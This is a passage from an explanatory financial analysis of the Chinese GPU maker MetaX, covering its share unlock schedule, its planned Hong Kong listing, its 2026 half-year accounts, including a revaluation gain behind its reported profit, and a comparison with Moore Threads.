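| Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | About 274 million | Most early investors; Huatai's subsidiary | 79% |
| December 2028 or later | 82.6 million | Chen Weiliang and the two partnerships he controls | 100% |

The June release, which MetaX announced a week beforehand, was too small to matter much, but the one due in September would increase the float by about 75%. The institutions whose shares would be released had paid CNY 104.66 a share, so they could sell at a profit even after a very large fall. Moore Threads had its first release earlier that month, and on 7 September its shares fell by the 20% daily limit to CNY 415.48, their lowest since listing, according to Yicai Global's *Moore Threads Falls by Limit After Chinese GPU Maker’s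 First Share Unlock* (2026).

Shares making up 2.73% of the company are due to unlock around 17 December 2026, which would add about a third to the float. Strategic investors other than Huatai's subsidiary hold 6,649,945 of them, and investors from before the IPO hold the other 4,269,296.

Most early investors must wait longer because of a rule on recently acquired shares. New shareholders who bought in the twelve months before the application must hold their shares for 36 months from the date of purchase. The same applies to new shares issued in the six months before the application, including those created by converting capital reserves. This probably explains why even long-standing investors can sell so little in December. One Sequoia China fund can sell about 512,000 of its 12.5 million shares. The releases between mid-2027 and mid-2028 cover about two-thirds of the company, so they will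 test the share price much more than anything in 2026.

Chen and his partnerships must hold their shares for at least three years from the listing. That period grows by twelve months if MetaX has not had a profitable year by the end of 2026, and by more if the losses continue after that. MetaX made a profit in the first half of 2026, so an extension looks less likely.

### A second listing in Hong Kong

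In June 2026 MetaX also announced a plan to raise more money by selling shares in Hong Kong. It plans to spend the proceeds on next-generation GPUs, investment in its supply chain and expansion abroad (Chen, 2026, *China’s Nvidia challenger MetaX eyes Hong Kong share sale*). By late July it had filed confidentially and was aiming to list by the end of the year, according to sources cited in *Chinese GPU start-up MetaX confidentially files for Hong Kong listing* (Chan, 2026).

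Selling shares at market prices would let MetaX benefit from the higher valuation it missed in its IPO. At the first-day closing price, it could raise another CNY 4.2 billion by selling about 5 million shares, compared with the 40.1 million it sold in Shanghai. Hong Kong investors may not pay that much, because trading in only a small part of MetaX's shares still sets the Shanghai price.

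## What do MetaX's accounts show, and how does its path compare with Moore Threads'?

MetaX sells its chips for more than twice what they cost to make, but its research and other expenses have so far exceeded its gross profit. Its net profit for the first half of 2026 came from an investment. Moore Threads applied on the same day as MetaX and listed twelve days earlier. Its shares rose less on their first day, but the company has since grown faster than MetaX.

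### Sales and losses

The table gives results in millions of yuan. The annual figures come from the summary of MetaX's 2025 annual report, published under its stock name, 沐曦股份. The half-year figures come from MetaX's unaudited half-year summary. Research spending is calculated from figures for that spending as a percentage of revenue.

| Period | Revenue | Net result | Result without non-recurring items | Operating cash flow | Research spending |
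|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 53 | −871 | −890 | −1,017 | 699 |
| 2024 | 743 | −1,409 | −1,044 | −2,148 | 901 |
| 2025 | 1,644 | −789 | −830 | −1,260 | 1,027 |
| First half of 2025 | 915 | −186 | −202 | −883 | 455 |
| First half of 2026 | 1,324 | +612 | −49 | −1,297 | 525 |

In 2022, before MetaX had a chip in mass production, its revenue was CNY 0.4 million. By the end of 2025 it had sold more than 55,000 GPUs, up from 25,000 nine months earlier. Revenue over those nine months was very roughly CNY 44,000 per GPU sold, though part of that was for other server components.

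MetaX's quarterly sales are uneven. It took in CNY 595 million in the second quarter of 2025 but about CNY 320 million in the quarters on either side. It even made a profit of CNY 47 million that quarter, or CNY 17 million without non-recurring items. The growth rate for 2026 therefore depends heavily on the period used for comparison. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 45% higher than a year earlier, but 82% higher than in the second half of 2025.

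MetaX lost CNY 789 million in 2025, slightly more than it had forecast. In its listing announcement of 16 December, two weeks before the end of the year, it forecast a loss of CNY 527–763 million. It had lost CNY 346 million by the end of September, so the forecast implied a fourth-quarter loss of at most CNY 417 million. The actual fourth-quarter loss was CNY 444 million. Revenue was within the forecast range, but about CNY 100 million below the middle. At MetaX's usual margins, that shortfall would have added only about CNY 55 million to the loss, so higher costs or write-downs probably mattered more.

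### Where did the 2026 profit come from?

In the first half of 2026, MetaX made a gross profit of CNY 757 million. It spent CNY 525 million on research, CNY 152 million on administration and CNY 127 million on selling, a total of CNY 804 million. After smaller items such as interest and tax, its ordinary business lost CNY 49 million, down from a loss of CNY 202 million a year earlier. At the same gross margin, about CNY 85 million more revenue would have eliminated the 2026 loss.

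The rest came from shares that MetaX holds in one or more other companies. Accounting rules require a company that holds shares as trading assets to revalue them at each reporting date and count any increase as profit, even if it sells none. MetaX had no such shares at the end of 2025 and CNY 994 million of them on 30 June 2026. It spent CNY 182 million on shareholdings in that half-year and recorded CNY 72 million of this in other categories, which implies that it paid about CNY 110 million for the shares it revalued. Their recorded value therefore rose to about nine times that amount in at most six months.

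The gain seems to belong to MetaX Shuzhi (沐曦数智), a subsidiary that MetaX set up in 2026. The subsidiary had no revenue but made an operating profit of CNY 884 million, almost exactly the difference between the shares' apparent cost and their June value. MetaX's note on its trading assets gives the total value of the shares but no company names. MetaX marked the report's section on securities investments as not applicable, so the shares may be in an unlisted company, in which case their value is an estimate rather than a market price.

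MetaX classed the whole revaluation gain, CNY 887 million before tax, as unsustainable. The gain brought in no cash, and MetaX might have to reverse some of it if the shares lose value. The profit of CNY 612 million is therefore poor evidence that the chip business has become profitable, though the smaller ordinary loss suggests that it is getting close.

The gain doesn't count towards leaving the growth tier, and it may not prevent the extra year of lock-up that Chen Weiliang faces if MetaX isn't profitable in 2026. His undertaking excludes non-recurring items from the test for a fall in profit, and the same definition may apply to the test for a profitable year. A longer lock-up is therefore more likely than the headline profit suggests.

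### Why do operations use so much cash?

MetaX's operations used CNY 1,297 million of cash in the first half of 2026, far more than its ordinary loss, mainly because it pays suppliers long before it receives the goods. Its advance payments rose by CNY 1,362 million in those six months, more than the entire cash outflow, to CNY 2,196 million.

MetaX says these payments are for raw materials but does not break them down. Most of the money is probably for wafers and HBM, which were its largest purchases in 2024. Five suppliers hold 99% of it. MetaX attributes the payments to industry custom, long purchasing cycles and the international situation. The sum is almost four times the cost of the goods it sold in the half-year. At the current margin, goods that cost CNY 2.2 billion would bring in about CNY 5.1 billion, so MetaX is probably both preparing for much higher sales and paying unusually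 early to secure scarce supplies.

Its inventories also show that MetaX is moving between two generations of chips. Raw materials fell from CNY 802 million to CNY 340 million during the half-year, while half-finished goods rose from CNY 557 million to CNY 825 million. MetaX has also fully written down idle production equipment for the N100 and C500 that originally cost CNY 214 million. It apparently doesn't expect to use that equipment again, which makes the C600 and its suppliers more important.

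Customers, by contrast, pay late. At the end of June they owed MetaX CNY 969 million after an allowance for bad debts, equal to 73% of half-year revenue. Most of this was less than three months old, as expected when sales are growing. But bills more than a year old had risen from CNY 19 million to CNY 233 million since December. The listing committee had asked about overdue bills in October 2025, before this increase. MetaX has set aside 20% of the value of the bills more than a year old in case customers don't pay.

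Five customers owed 60% of the money due to MetaX, so trouble at one or two of them could hurt it badly. Their share of sales may differ. MetaX has become less dependent on distributors, as direct sales rose from 42% of revenue to 65% in a year.

MetaX's strongest figure is its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of goods, which was 57% in the first half of 2026, up from 56% a year earlier. The margin was 62% on sales through distributors and 55% on direct sales, perhaps because direct customers buy more whole servers containing other companies' parts. The C600 entered mass production only in May, so these margins mostly reflect older chips. MetaX could earn less on the C600 if Chinese factories produce more faulty chips or charge more per wafer.

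### The IPO money and the Hong Kong plan

MetaX assigned the IPO proceeds to three research projects. The table gives the sums in millions of yuan.

| Project | IPO money assigned | Spent by 30 June 2026 | Planned completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| C600 and C700 | 2,459 | 439 | December 2027 |
| New inference chip | 453 | 0.2 | December 2028 |
| GPU technology for new uses | 987 | 0 | December 2029 |
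| Total | 3,899 | 439 | – |

About two-thirds of the first project's money is for the C700 and one-third for the C600. MetaX had spent 11% of the proceeds by the end of June, including CNY 260 million to reimburse itself for work it had funded before the listing. Research has continued despite the low figure. MetaX often pays from its other funds first and reimburses itself later, and it spent CNY 308 million on the C600 and C700 in the first half of 2026. It reports that all three projects are on schedule.

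MetaX did not urgently need the IPO money. Investors had already put in CNY 6.9 billion in the first half of 2025, considerably more than the IPO later raised. At the end of June 2026, MetaX had about CNY 8.4 billion in cash, bank deposits and wealth-management products, and no bank loans. That would last a little over three years if operations kept using cash at the first-half rate.

MetaX therefore plans to sell shares in Hong Kong more to fund expansion than to survive. Its shareholders have approved the plan, and their approval lasts 24 months. On 29 June they also elected Gao Bo as an independent director, partly because the listing requires one who normally lives in Hong Kong. When MetaX published its half-year report at the end of August, the sale still needed approval from mainland and Hong Kong regulators, and the company warned that it might not go ahead. The sale is partly meant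 to fund expansion abroad, which MetaX has barely started. Its only first-half revenue from outside mainland China was CNY 0.5 million from Hong Kong.

### How does Moore Threads compare?

Former employees of American GPU companies founded both MetaX and Moore Threads in 2020. Zhang Jianzhong ran Nvidia's business in China before starting Moore Threads in Beijing. The US government put Moore Threads on its Entity List in October 2023, so suppliers need a licence to send it American technology. The table's trading and first-half figures for Moore Threads come from two Yicai Global articles, a report on the company's September share release and a survey of GPU makers' results.

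| | MetaX | Moore Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' former employer | AMD | Nvidia |
| Products | AI chips; graphics chip in development | AI chips and graphics cards |
| US Entity List | Not on it at listing | Added in October 2023 |
| Days from acceptance to committee approval | 116 | 88 |
| Days from acceptance to CSRC registration | 135 | 122 |
| Offer price | CNY 104.66 | CNY 114.28 |
| Raised before costs | CNY 4.2 billion | CNY 8.0 billion |
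| Company value at offer price, as a multiple of first-half 2025 revenue | 46 | About 77 |
| First-day gain | 693% | 425% |
| Shares tradable on first day | 4.53% | About 6% |
| Revenue, first half of 2026 | CNY 1.32 billion (up 45%) | CNY 1.7 billion (up 147%) |
| Net result, first half of 2026 | Profit of CNY 612 million | Loss of CNY 11.6 million |
| Research spending, first half of 2026 | CNY 525 million | CNY 769 million |

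MetaX's net result looks far better than Moore Threads' only because of an investment gain. Its ordinary business also lost money. A fair comparison would need Moore Threads' result without non-recurring items too. Moore Threads has higher sales, and they are growing faster.

Moore Threads reached committee approval 28 days sooner than MetaX, but CSRC registration only 13 days sooner. China's eight-day National Day holiday explains some of the difference, because it fell after Moore Threads' committee meeting but before MetaX's and so lengthened a different stage of the review for each company.

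The remaining difference could reflect how quickly each company answered the exchange's questions. MetaX's unpaid bills and sales contracts may also have taken longer to examine. Being on the Entity List did not visibly slow Moore Threads, and may have helped if officials gave priority to companies under US sanctions, but two cases are too few to test this.

MetaX's shares rose 693% on their first day of trading and Moore Threads' rose 425%, and the offer prices could account for the whole difference. Relative to revenue, Moore Threads' offer price was about two-thirds higher than MetaX's, which left less room for a jump. At the close of their first days, investors valued Moore Threads at about 400 times its first-half 2025 revenue and MetaX at about 360 times, which is much closer than the gains suggest.

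Moore Threads also had more shares available to trade, and its buyers had no recent GPU listing to use as a guide. All three differences would tend to make its first-day gain smaller, so nobody can separate their effects by comparing only these two companies. Biren and Iluvatar CoreX have since gone public in Hong Kong, under different rules, and Enflame has applied to go public.

The comparison also depends on which day is used. Moore Threads' shares kept rising and peaked on their fifth trading day at CNY 941.08, 723% above the offer price, which was a bigger gain than MetaX made on its first day. Investors may have needed a few days to bid Moore Threads up as much as they bid up MetaX in one.

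### What happened when Moore Threads' shares unlocked?

On 7 September 2026, 25.8 million Moore Threads shares, or 5.5% of the company, became tradable, and the share price fell by the 20% daily limit. It closed 31% below its first-day close and 56% below its peak. The institutions free to sell still had a paper gain of 264%, according to Yicai Global, so they had good reason to do so. Investors had known the date in advance, and Moore Threads had announced the details in August. If the release caused the fall, the earlier price had depended partly on a shortage of tradable shares. One day's trading can't prove that, but it fits the explanation for the first-day jumps.

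A much larger release of 185.9 million shares, almost 40% of Moore Threads, is due on 7 December 2026 and would make about half of the company tradable. MetaX's release that month is far smaller, so Moore Threads' share price will be exposed to a large supply of newly tradable shares well before MetaX's is.
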